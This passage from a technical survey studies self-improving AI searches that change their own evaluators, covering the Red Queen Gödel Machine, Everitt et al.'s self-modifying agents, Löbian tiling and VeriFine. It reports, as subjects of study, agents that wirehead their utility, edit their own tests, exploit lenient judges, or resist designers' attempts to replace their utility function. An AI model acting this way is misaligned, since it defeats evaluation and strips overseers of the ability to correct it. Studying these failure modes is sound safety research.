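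The hall of fame is harder to transfer to judges. Losing to an old robot still shows a real weakness, but an old judge may have been retired because it was wrong, and requiring new versions to satisfy it would preserve its mistakes. For example, approval from the lenient earlier reviewers in Iacob and colleagues' coding search would add very little.

A better approach is to store the outputs that fooled earlier judges, with labels that people have checked independently, and test each new judge on them. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes many failures of coevolution to the lack of a reference that is stable and continually improving. The stored outputs could serve as such a reference if people keep the existing labels unchanged and add new cases as the agents find new tricks. A judge that does better on this collection has made historical progress in Miconi's sense, but it may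 still be vulnerable to tricks that no agent has tried.

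## Can a system judge a change to its own criterion?

When people test a new judge on stored outputs with human labels, those labels are the standard for accepting the judge. The labels can be wrong too, and replacing them requires another standard. Any search that can change its criterion has this problem, because it needs some criterion for accepting or rejecting the change. That could be the current criterion, the proposed one, both together, or a separate fixed standard.

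### Four ways to decide

Let a be the system if it keeps its present criterion k, and b the system if it adopts a new criterion k′. Each includes the later versions that the choice would lead to, so a real search could only estimate their scores. The four rules accept the change under these conditions:

- Outgoing criterion: V_k(b) > V_k(a)
- Incoming criterion: V_k′(b) > V_k′(a)
- Both together: both of these inequalities hold
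- Fixed standard m: V_m(b) > V_m(a)

Every inequality has the same criterion on both sides, so each comparison is sound. The rules differ in which changes they allow. For example, a search for computer programs might currently use as its criterion the share of tasks whose tests a program passes. The table gives invented results for three possible replacements for this criterion. The first figure in each cell is the result the search would reach if it kept the present criterion, and the second is the result after the change.

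| Proposed criterion | Score by the present criterion | Score by the proposed criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The same tests, run faster | 70% → 74% | 70% → 74% |
| Passes the tests and has no security flaw | 70% → 67% | 40% → 60% |
| Length of the program, as a share of the limit | 70% → 20% | 30% → 95% |

The outgoing criterion accepts only the faster tests, which let the search try more versions in the same time. It rejects the absurd change to length, but also the useful security check. A system that pursues k usually does better by k than one that pursues something else, so this rule rejects almost every change of aim. It allows better means to the same aim, such as a judge that uses less compute and gives the same verdicts.

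All three changes pass under the incoming criterion, because a search that rewards length will produce longer programs than one that doesn't. Judging changes by the incoming criterion lets people correct a bad criterion but gives almost no protection against adopting one. The search could also switch from tests to length and back again, and each switch would be approved.

Requiring both criteria to approve blocks the change to length, but the old criterion keeps its veto. If some versions score well by exploiting a fault in the old criterion, repairing the fault will probably lower scores under that criterion, and the rule will then block the repair. The rule also doesn't protect a long lineage if the search judges each change without foreseeing the later ones. Suppose a search moves from V1 to V4 in three changes, and each version has its own criterion. Each change gains 0.1 under the outgoing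 and incoming criteria but loses 0.3 under the other two. Both criteria approve every change, yet V4 scores lower than V1 under all four, by 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5.

A fixed standard, m, can accept the security check and still reject length. For example, people could check whether a sample of programs works and is secure. The Red Queen Gödel Machine similarly uses human-labelled data to choose between evaluators. The search can then revise its working criterion while m keeps the results comparable. But any fault in m persists, and the search may come to exploit it. A proposal to correct m raises the original question again.

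### Agents that foresee their own changes

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have reason to change its own utility function. In their model, the agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation. The action can also replace the agent's utility function or its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions.

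They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value a possible action at step t:

Hedonistic: E_present[ Σ γ^(i−t) u_{i+1}(h_i) ]

Ignorant: E_present[ Σ γ^(i−t) u_t(h_i) ]

Realistic: E_future[ Σ γ^(i−t) u_t(h_i) ]

The sum covers every step i from t onwards. The history h_i contains the actions and observations up to step i, but not the self-modifications. u_t is the utility function in place at step t, with values from 0 to 1, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. E_present is the expected value if the present policy makes all the future choices. E_future is the expected value if each future choice is made by the policy in place at that step.

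Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. We can assume that good play earns 0.5 per step on average and careless play earns 0.1.

| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
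|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function because it scores the altered future with the altered function. In effect, it compares V_k′(b) with V_k(a), which is the same unsound comparison across criteria. Everitt and colleagues prove that always setting its utility to 1 is an optimal policy for such an agent. Foresight would not help, because a hedonistic agent that correctly predicted its own careless play would still give that play the maximum score.

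The ignorant agent judges a change to itself by its present utility function, but it assumes that it will keep acting as well as it does now. It therefore expects the change to make no difference, and may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent predicts that it would have no reason to play well after the change. By its present utility function, that future is worth 0.5 for the current move and 0.9 for all the careless play afterwards, so the agent keeps the function it has. It needs both features to reach this decision. Foreseeing its own changes lets it predict the bad chess, and using its present utility function makes that count as a loss.

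The realistic agent thus judges a change by the criterion it would replace, and fully anticipates how the change would affect its later behavior. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good by the original utility function. The agent may still modify itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that do no harm by that standard.

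The proof assumes that the agent knows the consequences of each modification and always makes the best choice. It also assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time, which is the hardest case for safety. Neither the utility function nor the world responds to the modification itself, so the result doesn't depend on designers punishing self-modification.

The theorem covers changes to the agent but not to the evidence it receives. The chess agent could still tamper with the program that reports who won. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly tautological, because they measure performance by the same utility function the agent maximises.

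### What small errors do over time

No real system always makes the best choice, so *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents in the same model that make limited errors. One kind of agent makes choices that each have an expected value within ε of the best available.

Such an agent may accept a modification that ruins its distant future, because discounting makes the loss look small today. A loss of δ from step t onwards counts as only γ^(t−1) δ at step 1. The agent can overlook a loss of up to ε, so the expected loss at step t can be almost as large as

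min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most the agent could have gained from that point on. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 at step 1 and about 1 at step 23. By step 45 it has reached 10, which is all the agent could have gained.

Tětek and colleagues also examined agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low. Self-modification does not increase the harm from these errors. If the utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), whether or not it can modify itself. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.2 out of a possible 10. The limit is the same at the thousandth step as at the first, because the agent keeps its slightly wrong function.

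This supports preserving a criterion that is nearly right, since errors in choosing replacements can compound while a fixed small error does not. But the bounds describe the worst case and don't show how fast a typical agent would deteriorate. The model also leaves out any way for people to correct the agent. The growing loss matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent's discounting implies. Designers often would, because they may use discounting simply to keep the computation manageable.

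A self-modifying search that accepts changes based on a few dozen tasks regularly makes imperfect choices. It most resembles the first kind of agent, but it doesn't plan ahead as these agents do.

### Why a standard of proof declines

Requiring proof seems to offer a way to avoid choosing wrongly. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, must prove that a rewrite is better than keeping its present code. When a rewrite can replace the part of the machine that approves later actions and rewrites, the machine must also prove something about decisions its successor has yet to make.

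*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why judging a change to one's own criterion is harder than approving a single action. An agent that delegates must affirm in advance that any judgement its successor might make will be correct. It can't check those judgements one at a time, because a more capable successor may find proofs that the agent could not. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, describe the general task as reasoning reliably about future versions of oneself that may be far more intelligent.

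Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They say that agents *tile* if each one would approve a successor much like itself, so that the design repeats like a tile. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it finds a proof, in a formal system T, that the action achieves its goal G. If it wants to build a successor with the same rule, it has to prove in T that the successor's actions will achieve G. The natural argument has three steps:

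1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.
2. If T proves that an action achieves G, then the action achieves G.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will achieve G.

The first step follows from the successor's code. The second is the claim that T is trustworthy, which T cannot in general prove about itself. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S. So if T could prove the second step for every action, it would prove that every action achieves G, including harmful ones, and the agent's standard would rule out nothing.

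A stronger system can justify trust in a weaker one. Let T1 be T0 plus, for every statement S, the assumption "if T0 proves S, then S". An agent that uses T1 can carry out the argument for a successor that uses T0. If T2 is built from T1 and T3 from T2 in the same way, an agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, and so on down to T0, where the series ends. Starting from T100 allows more generations, but the series still ends at T0.

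The goal stays the same throughout this lineage, and every action still requires a proof, but each successor can prove less than the one before. A late successor may reject a safe and useful action that an early one would have taken, because its system is too weak to prove that the action is safe. The acceptance rule has therefore drifted, even though each agent correctly approved the next.

### Attempts to stop the decline

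One way to avoid this problem, mentioned in *Paradoxes of rational agency*, is to restrict which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. If the part that checks proofs is off limits, for example, the machine doesn't need to approve a replacement for it. This restriction is another form of fixed higher standard, and it rules out any improvement to the protected part.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the obstacle and let an agent approve successors without working down a finite series. They considered these only a partial solution, and left open what criterion a self-modifying agent should use if it reasons with probabilities. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* calls the existing constructions clever but nonstandard.

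Another approach changes the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three principles that lead to Löb's theorem once an agent can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. For knowledge, the principles are that the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, knows that it knows these things, and knows every theorem of its logic. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief include all three and become inconsistent for such agents. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency, but an agent that uses one still has to establish that a particular successor meets its standard.

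Agents that reason with probabilities may not need a proof to trust a successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. Roughly speaking, an agent of this kind can expect its successor's conclusions to be reliable without proving that they are always true.

Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their standards. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility and use versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. These are sketches about idealised agents, so they don't yet offer a method for checking a real successor. The growing losses that Tětek and colleagues derived also suggest that small errors of choice could undermine such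 results.

### When the criterion itself changes

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) sorts self-modification into four regimes according to the deepest part of the system that changes.

| Regime | What the system changes | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing about how it works | A program that follows a fixed table of rules |
| Local | A low-level rule | A network's weights, if the training algorithm is part of the system |
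| Structural | A control rule, or the mechanism that makes modifications | A system that searches for a better architecture for itself |
| Evaluative | The criterion that selects modifications | No uncontroversial example yet |

A system can make a deep change to itself without understanding what it is changing. Koch calls a modification *reflexive* if the system's representation of what it is changing helps to cause the change, and *blind* if the system has no such representation. A system could therefore revise its criterion blindly, without representing it as a criterion.

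The classification also depends on what counts as the system. When engineers change a reward function and retrain a model, the engineers, not the model, revise the criterion. Defining the system to include the engineers changes what is being studied, but it doesn't make the model any more self-modifying.

Koch places the Darwin Gödel Machine in the structural regime because it rewrites its own code but not its selection criteria. The Atari-playing agents that edited their own tests come closer to the evaluative regime, but they couldn't change the procedure that directed those edits.

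The evaluative regime leads to a regress. If the old criterion authorises the new one, the revision still rests on the old criterion's judgement. If a third criterion authorises it, somebody has to say what that criterion is and why it should decide, and it may need revision too. Koch calls this difficulty the *evaluative lock*.

On Koch's account, any definite decision needs some criterion that stays stable while the decision is made. That criterion may be revised later, and Koch doesn't propose a final one that would end the regress. A system can therefore revise all of its criteria over time, but never all at once. Any guarantee about a revision holds only relative to whatever stayed stable.

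Koch describes three ways in which a criterion can change under these conditions:

- The surroundings can gradually reshape it without any explicit decision.
- The agent can commit itself to an experience that will change its preferences in ways it can't fully predict, as people sometimes do.
- If the system can be copied, it can test some modifications on an isolated copy and judge the results by its earlier criterion.

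The third way is the safest for an AI system, because the original survives a failed trial. But the decision still depends on the earlier criterion, so a real correction may be rejected for the same reasons as before. Successful trials don't show that the judge is reliable either. Lu points out that even a sound procedure for choosing successors doesn't certify a learned judge from the data used to select those successors.

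### What preservation protects and what it entrenches

Keeping the present criterion lets early and late versions be compared on one scale and protects the system's ability to recover from mistakes. The next evaluation may reveal a faulty change to an ordinary skill, but if the evaluation itself is changed badly, that fault and later ones may go undetected. Pu and colleagues warn that a change to the improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier verification results. If the mechanism can also change the procedures for auditing and rollback, people may lose the ability to find and reverse a bad revision.

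An agent that preserves its criterion also preserves the criterion's mistakes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their realistic agent. If its designers specified the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to replace it. If they meant it to learn a better utility function from experience, it has reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn, because its present function assigns no value to serving a different one later. It may also stop exploring when exploration lowers its expected utility, and so keep false beliefs about the world.

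The bound that Tětek and colleagues give for a wrong utility function is reassuring only when the error is small. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.5 at each step, the bound is 10, which is the most the agent could gain. A criterion that omits something important, such as security in the earlier table, may have an error this large in the cases that matter.

A rule can also limit a search even when it contains no mistake about which results are correct. In an experiment by Lu, a system that repaired small programs was allowed to edit only some of their parts. Learning from counterexamples reduced the average number of checks from 41 to fewer than 6, but the system could still reach only 81 different target functions. With permission to edit every part, it could reach 2,187, and better search under the old rule could not have reached the additional functions.

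Lu's definition of a correct program stayed the same when the permissions changed, so people could relax one part of the criterion and use the unchanged part to confirm that the new solutions were genuine. This is harder if the definition of correctness is wrong, because the evidence against it has to come from outside the system's standard.

Current searches such as the Darwin Gödel Machine don't plan to protect their criteria, as the realistic agent would. The people running such a search can replace its evaluator whenever they have good enough evidence against it. They still need to prevent the search from replacing the evaluator itself, which is easier when the evidence and the power to approve a replacement stay outside the loop.

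## How can a search replace its evaluator without mixing incompatible scores?

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) lets a search replace its evaluators, but bases each replacement on labelled examples that the search can't change. It keeps every evaluator unchanged between replacements and deletes the scores that a retired evaluator influenced. Iacob and colleagues built it on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), so it still chooses each parent by the record of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

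### How one epoch works

Each version in the RQGM's archive is a folder of code that contains several agents. In the paper-writing experiment, these are a writer, a reviewer and a *meta-agent*, which edits the code in the folder, including its own. A new version can therefore have a better writer, a better reviewer or both.

One frozen reviewer scores the papers of every writer in the archive for a whole *epoch*, a stretch of the search in which the criterion stays the same. Meanwhile, the search tests the reviewers inside the versions as candidates for the next epoch on an *anchor*, here a set of 100 human-written papers, half accepted and half rejected by people.

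The search proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the current evaluators.
2. Either create a new version or test an existing one on one more task. The number of versions grows roughly as N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far, so 1,000 tests allow about 63 versions.
3. At a checkpoint, compare each current evaluator with the candidates on the anchor, and replace it if a candidate does better.
4. After a replacement, delete every result that depended on the old evaluator and recompute the scores that used those results.
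5. Start the next epoch.

The meta-agent sees results only for a separate set of training examples. The search uses the anchor to choose evaluators, and a third set of examples stays unused until the search ends.

### How a candidate replaces the current evaluator

For each candidate, the search counts the correct answers S and the wrong answers F on the anchor. It then computes a cautious estimate of accuracy, which Iacob and colleagues call the *best belief*:

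BB = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy is, given the results so far. A candidate that judges 9 of 10 papers correctly has a higher raw accuracy than a current reviewer that judges 80 of 100 correctly, but its best belief is only 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the reviewer. The search therefore keeps the current reviewer, as it also does when there is a tie.

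In an essay on the system, Iacob and colleagues write that the rule promotes a challenger only when they are fairly sure it is better. The rule protects against promoting candidates with few trials. But once a candidate has had as many trials as the current reviewer, one extra correct answer is enough for it to replace that reviewer. A candidate with 81 correct answers out of 100 would replace a reviewer with 80, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

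The guarantee for a replacement concerns Q(e), the exact accuracy of evaluator e on the whole anchor. If every candidate's estimate is within η of its true Q, then

Q(new) ≥ max Q(candidates) − 2η

The loss can approach 2η because the estimate may be η too low for the best candidate and η too high for the winner. With η = 0.03, a reviewer with a true accuracy of 0.80 might be estimated at 0.77 and lose to one whose true accuracy is just over 0.74. The loss in accuracy would then be almost 0.06.

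Such losses don't have to add up over many replacements, because the bound compares the winner with the best of all the candidates, including any earlier evaluators still among them. The archive keeps old versions and their anchor results, so a search can always include them.

An η of 0.03 is optimistic for an anchor of this size. With 80 of 100 correct, the best belief is 0.07 below the observed accuracy, and reducing that gap to 0.03 would take roughly 500 trials. The gap matters less in practice than it does in the bound, because candidates with similar accuracy and similar numbers of trials have about the same gap.

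### Which scores the search deletes

Every test result in the archive has a tag listing the evaluators that affected it. An evaluator can affect a result by scoring it, or by helping to produce or select the material for the test. A writer's acceptance rate depends on the frozen reviewer, but a candidate reviewer's accuracy on the anchor and a coding agent's result on executable tests do not.

Suppose a version's reviewer judged 12 of 20 anchor papers correctly, and the frozen reviewer accepted 18 of 20 papers by the version's writer. The combined record is 30 of 40, or 75%. When the search replaces the frozen reviewer, it deletes the 18 acceptances and 2 rejections, which leaves 12 of 20, or 60%. The papers stay in storage, so if the search returns to this version, the new reviewer can read them and the writer doesn't have to write new ones. If the new reviewer reads ten and accepts three,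 the record becomes 15 of 30, or 50%.

This stops a weaker version from staying ahead because of passes from a lenient judge, as happened in the earlier example of pooled records. Iacob and colleagues also decided against rescaling the old scores because that would still mix evidence from two criteria.

After the deletion, every remaining result is valid under the current criterion. HGM's theory assumes a fixed criterion, so it applies to each epoch separately but not to the whole search. The theory may fail even within an epoch if a supplier updates the language model behind a frozen evaluator.

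### Why the checkpoints get further apart

Each replacement creates work, because old versions need new scores before the search can judge them as well as it did before. The RQGM therefore allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on. At a checkpoint after c tests, at most c old results need new scores. For a budget of B tests, the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … < 2B

The main experiments with GPT-5.5 had a budget of 12,288 tests. The checkpoints up to 8,192 require at most 16,383 new scores in total. A checkpoint every 100 tests would require at most about 750,000. Either total would be lower if the search never returned to some of the old versions.

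The wide spacing also makes the search slow to correct late mistakes. If an evaluator takes over at test 4,096 and the writers soon learn to exploit it, that evaluator still scores them until test 8,192.

### Training reviewers on their predecessors' mistakes

The anchor contains only human-written papers, so a reviewer can do well on it and still be too lenient with AI-written ones. Iacob and colleagues address this with an *adversarial pool*. When a reviewer loses its place, the AI-written papers it had accepted go into the pool, and later candidates get credit for rejecting them. The score for a candidate becomes

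Q_P = ½ p₊ + ¼ p₋ + ¼ r

where p₊ is its accuracy on the anchor papers that people accepted, p₋ is its accuracy on those they rejected, and r is the share of the pool it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores only 0.5.

Each replacement changes the pool, so it also changes this objective. A reviewer that rejects 60% of the old pool but 20% of the new one scores 0.10 lower, even though the reviewer itself has not changed. If δ is the largest such change for any evaluator, the possible loss in a replacement grows from 2η to 2η + δ. With η = 0.03 and δ = 0.10, it rises from 0.06 to 0.16. The accuracies p₊ and p₋ still refer to the same anchor papers, so each remains comparable across epochs.

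The reviewer that won under this adversarial objective accepted 32% of the held-out human papers and 29% to 31% of the papers by the RQGM's writers. A reviewer from a fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of the human papers and 81% to 86% of the papers by the same writers. The adversarial reviewer agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the fixed-evaluator reviewer, but with 100 papers this difference could be due to chance.

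Similar acceptance rates show a reviewer's fairness only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody has established. No human reviewer saw the AI-written papers. The pool treats every acceptance by the old reviewer as a mistake, so if some of the accepted papers were good, it rewards new reviewers for rejecting them.

### What happens without deletion or replacement

Iacob and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the order of the versions before and after each evaluator replacement, where 1 means that the order stayed the same. In the paper-writing search that kept its old scores, the correlation remained at 0.90 or higher, so a new reviewer had little effect on which versions the search favoured. When the coding, paper-writing and proof-writing searches deleted old scores, the correlation settled well below 1.

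Deleting results would reorder the versions somewhat even if the old and new reviewers agreed, because a ranking based on fewer results is noisier. But the old order didn't return as new results came in, which suggests that the new reviewers gave higher scores to different versions. The leading lineage survived the replacements, so the search didn't start over.

A different order isn't necessarily a better one. The following results from the same experiments, with 95% intervals, show how well the reviewers did:

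| Search | Papers accepted by the search's own reviewer | Reviewer's accuracy on the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.1% ± 3.5 | 95.0% ± 10.3 |
| No adversarial pool | 89.5% ± 13.7 | 91.2% ± 7.4 |
| No deletion | 90.0% ± 10.7 | 92.9% ± 10.8 |
| Fixed reviewer | 100.0% ± 1.7 | 78.2% ± 4.4 |

As before, only the last column allows a comparison between searches. At the end, the fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of its writer's papers, so its scores could no longer show which writer was better. It was also clearly less accurate than the reviewers from the other three searches. The differences among those three are too small to rank them, and an interval as wide as ±10.3 suggests only about 20 trials. The experiment therefore supports replacing the reviewer, but doesn't show that deletion leads to a more accurate one.

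The accuracies may also be slightly too high for the searches that replaced their reviewers, since those reviewers were selected for doing well on the anchor. In the main experiment, which used a stronger language model and separate test papers, the fixed-evaluator search produced the most accurate reviewer, which scored 88%, compared with 84% for the RQGM's best reviewer.

A smaller experiment on mathematical proofs included a control in which the prover and the grader both evolved, but the search never used a new grader to score the provers. The control's final grader matched human grades on 65.7% of 548 proofs, compared with 67.3% for the full method. The control's prover scored 3.05 out of 7, compared with 3.60 for the full method. The 95% intervals are about 20 percentage points wide for the graders and two marks wide for the provers, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse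 either result.

### Results on fixed tests

Coding offers a better check, because executable tests can score the final agents from any search. In these experiments, the RQGM kept the tests as part of its criterion and added a code reviewer that evolved alongside the coding agent. On DeepSWE, its best agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the best agent from the fixed-evaluator search solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. On Polyglot, the RQGM's agent solved 71.7% of 166 tasks and the fixed-evaluator search's agent solved 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. To find its Polyglot agent, the RQGM used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer *tokens*, the units of text that language models process.

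It isn't clear how much the changing reviewer contributed on DeepSWE. The search replaced its reviewer 11 times, but only three of those replacements came before it produced the best coding agent. All but the last reviewer accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the tests, so their verdicts could hardly have guided the search.

The benefit may have come from shared code instead. Of the 52 accepted modifications that changed code, 83% affected code that the coding agent and the reviewer shared, or changed both. For example, an edit that helps the reviewer read a repository may also help the coding agent. If so, a search could get much of the benefit by evolving a reviewer without using it as a judge.

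The DeepSWE experiment also shows that progress on an anchor can be slow to carry over to the search. Over the first three replacements, the reviewer's best belief on the anchor rose from 0.03 to 0.22, but it kept accepting nearly everything. The final reviewer reached 0.48 on the anchor. On the 337 code changes in the earlier comparison of reviewers, its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracies on good and bad changes, was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the earlier reviewers and 0.50 for guessing.

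One experiment changed the tasks instead of the evaluator, and it is the only comparison with several searches per condition. Agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. In five searches the walking task stayed the same, and in five others the RQGM added obstacles after 20 tests and larger ones after 50. Iacob and colleagues then had the best agent from each search write rewards for jumping, which was not part of any search and so gave both groups a common test. The robots reached an average height of 0.365 metres after the searches with obstacles and 0.306 metres after the others. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without.

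### Why writers and provers have no overall winner

The anchor makes successive reviewers comparable, but not the writers they score. Acceptance rates from different epochs come from different reviewers, so we can't use them to determine which writer is better, even if we know the later reviewer is more accurate. Iacob and colleagues therefore treat the best writer of each epoch as an *epoch-local* winner and have a fixed panel of judges score all the winners after the search. Provers need the same treatment, but coding agents don't because their executable tests stay the same throughout.

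The choice of panel can change which prover scores higher. One of the three graders on the proof panel had evolved in the same search as the RQGM's best prover. With that grader included, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 and the human-designed one averaged 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues left it out, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

The grades for complete proofs show the same pattern. The co-evolved grader gave full marks to 60% of the evolved prover's proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the human-designed prover's proofs. The co-evolved grader may have recognised good proofs that the others missed, but the prover may also have learned what this grader tends to accept.

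The RQGM writers' lead doesn't depend on a co-evolved judge in this way. One of the four reviewers in the earlier table came from the RQGM. Without it, the average acceptance rate is 25.7% for the writer from the fixed-evaluator search, and 42.0% and 43.7% for the two RQGM writers. The other three reviewers are also language models, so human readers still need to confirm the result.

### A moving judge for training and a fixed one for comparison

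A search can also use separate judges from the start, a changeable one to guide training and a fixed one to measure progress. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *VeriFine* with a model that takes driving video as input, explains the situation in words and plans a path.

The moving judge scores the explanation directly from the video, using a written rubric. It supplies the training reward and helps choose the training examples. The fixed judge compares the explanation with one written by a person, so it works only on examples that people have annotated. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.82 on a test set.

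The system asks people to help revise the moving judge when progress under the fixed judge levels off, or when the two measures of progress diverge:

G = |ΔR − ΔP|

where ΔR is the change in the moving judge's reward and ΔP is the change in performance according to the fixed judge. A large G means that the reward no longer tracks performance on the fixed examples. People then correct the judge's verdicts on difficult cases. The system accepts a new rubric only if it agrees better with people on the new cases without getting much worse on the old ones.

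The first judge clearly needed revision after the first round. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on ordinary driving scenes, but only 0.07 on the difficult scenes that became important in the second round, such as pedestrians stepping into the lane. Keeping this judge would have left the search with almost no guidance on those scenes. The revised judge reached a correlation of 0.74 on them.

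Zhou, Luo and colleagues trained the driving model afresh from the same starting point in each round, with the same amount of training. The fixed judge gave these results on 2,772 test examples:

| Driving model | Score from the fixed judge | Score from the final moving judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.56 | 68.05 |
| First round | 67.30 | 77.51 |
| Second round | 70.59 | 79.61 |
| Third round | 71.61 | 83.13 |

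Scores within each column can be compared fairly between rounds because a single judge produced them all. The gain is 11 points under the fixed judge in the first column and 15 under the final moving judge in the second. The larger gain may partly reflect what the third-round model learned about the moving judge, which was its source of reward during training. The fixed judge can also undervalue good explanations that differ from the human ones, which may explain some of the difference.

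The fixed judge also detected a failure that the final moving judge missed. When the first moving judge supplied the reward and the training examples were chosen at random, the model's score fell from 60.56 to 58.71 under the fixed judge but rose slightly, from 68.05 to 68.90, under the final moving judge. The planned paths support the fixed judge's result, since their average distance from the human driver's path grew from 2.14 to 2.59 metres.

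Over the successful rounds, the explanations improved considerably by the fixed judge's standard, but the planned paths hardly changed. By the third round, the average distance was 2.12 metres, almost the same as before training.

*ImageRSI* (2026) describes a related arrangement for generating images, in which the judge stays fixed within a task and developers retrain it between rounds. They don't treat an image as correct just because the current judge accepted it. But other models supply the new training labels, so errors they share with the judge can survive retraining.

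### An outside evaluator that becomes more exact

Agents that build machine-learning models rely on short training runs or small samples of data because fully training each candidate would take too much compute. If each candidate has its own short test, the scores aren't comparable even within one round.

In *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues move control of these tests from the candidates to an external layer, which evaluates every candidate under identical conditions. The layer makes the tests more faithful to full training as the search converges, so the search can discard weak candidates early with little compute and later get more reliable scores for the few that remain.

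Even a more faithful test changes the criterion, so its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Suppose candidate A reaches an error of 0.20 after ten minutes of training, and candidate B reaches 0.18 after an hour. A may do better than B if it also trains for an hour. A search of this kind would have to retrain its surviving candidates under the new conditions to compare them fairly with newcomers, which should be practical if few have survived.

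On a task of predicting air pressure in a medical ventilator, a single 12-hour run by Baskaran and colleagues reached an average error of 0.1354, lower than any earlier method's. One run on one task can't show how much the external layer contributed.

*ArchPilot* (2025) has a separate evaluation agent combine several measures that take little compute. The agent changes their weights as results come in and maintains a calibrated conversion from the combined measure to true scores. Without this conversion, each change of weights would put the candidates on a new scale. ArchPilot's machine-learning agents beat 66% of human teams on average in a set of competitions, compared with 60% and 55% for two earlier systems.

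Three of these designs handle a change of evaluator as follows:

| Design | When the evaluator changes | What links scores from before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | At checkpoints, if a candidate does better on the anchor | Nothing until the new evaluator re-scores old outputs |
| VeriFine | When progress stalls or the two judges disagree | A fixed judge that scores the model from every round |
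| ArchPilot | As new results change the weights | A conversion to true scores |

The fixed judge in VeriFine provides a continuous record of progress. The RQGM avoids having to run such a judge on every version, but people can't see whether the writers have improved until a panel scores them after the search.

### When replacement is worth the trouble

A fixed evaluator is a sensible default if its only fault is noise. Lu shows that repeating a check and taking the majority verdict makes it more reliable without changing what it accepts. If each run is right with probability at least 2/3, the majority of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is less than 0.4% for 101 runs. Earlier scores remain comparable because they still refer to the same standard.

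Repetition doesn't help if the judge is consistently wrong, and such a judge must be corrected or replaced. A reviewer that overrates fluent but empty papers will do so on most runs, and a majority vote will only make the error more regular. Lu points out that the result doesn't cover correlated calls to a judge, and that repeated agreement doesn't show a learned judge is sound.

Iacob and colleagues argue more broadly that people should improve evaluation systematically and automatically as a system's abilities grow. In their view, a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it. Two examples support this view: the first VeriFine judge failed on exactly the cases that mattered next, and the fixed reviewer came to accept every paper.

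But an anchor also limits how an evaluator can evolve. Evaluators can drift away from the target while their scores on a weak or biased anchor rise, and even with a good anchor they learn only the distinctions in its labels, though they stay accurate. Iacob and colleagues suggest adding other objectives and using the anchor mainly as a guardrail, as they did with the adversarial pool. Each added objective needs its own justification, which for the pool would require people to read its papers. Using no anchor is riskier still, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed in an experiment where the metric collapsed.

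Replacing the evaluator has so far produced only small gains where a good fixed test exists. In coding, the gains were two or three tasks, which executable tests could confirm. The largest gains were in paper writing, which has no such test and where only language models have judged the results. Researchers could test these gains by saving the best writers from the first and last epochs and asking human reviewers to judge their papers without knowing which writer produced them.

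## How can scores from different evaluators be put on one scale?

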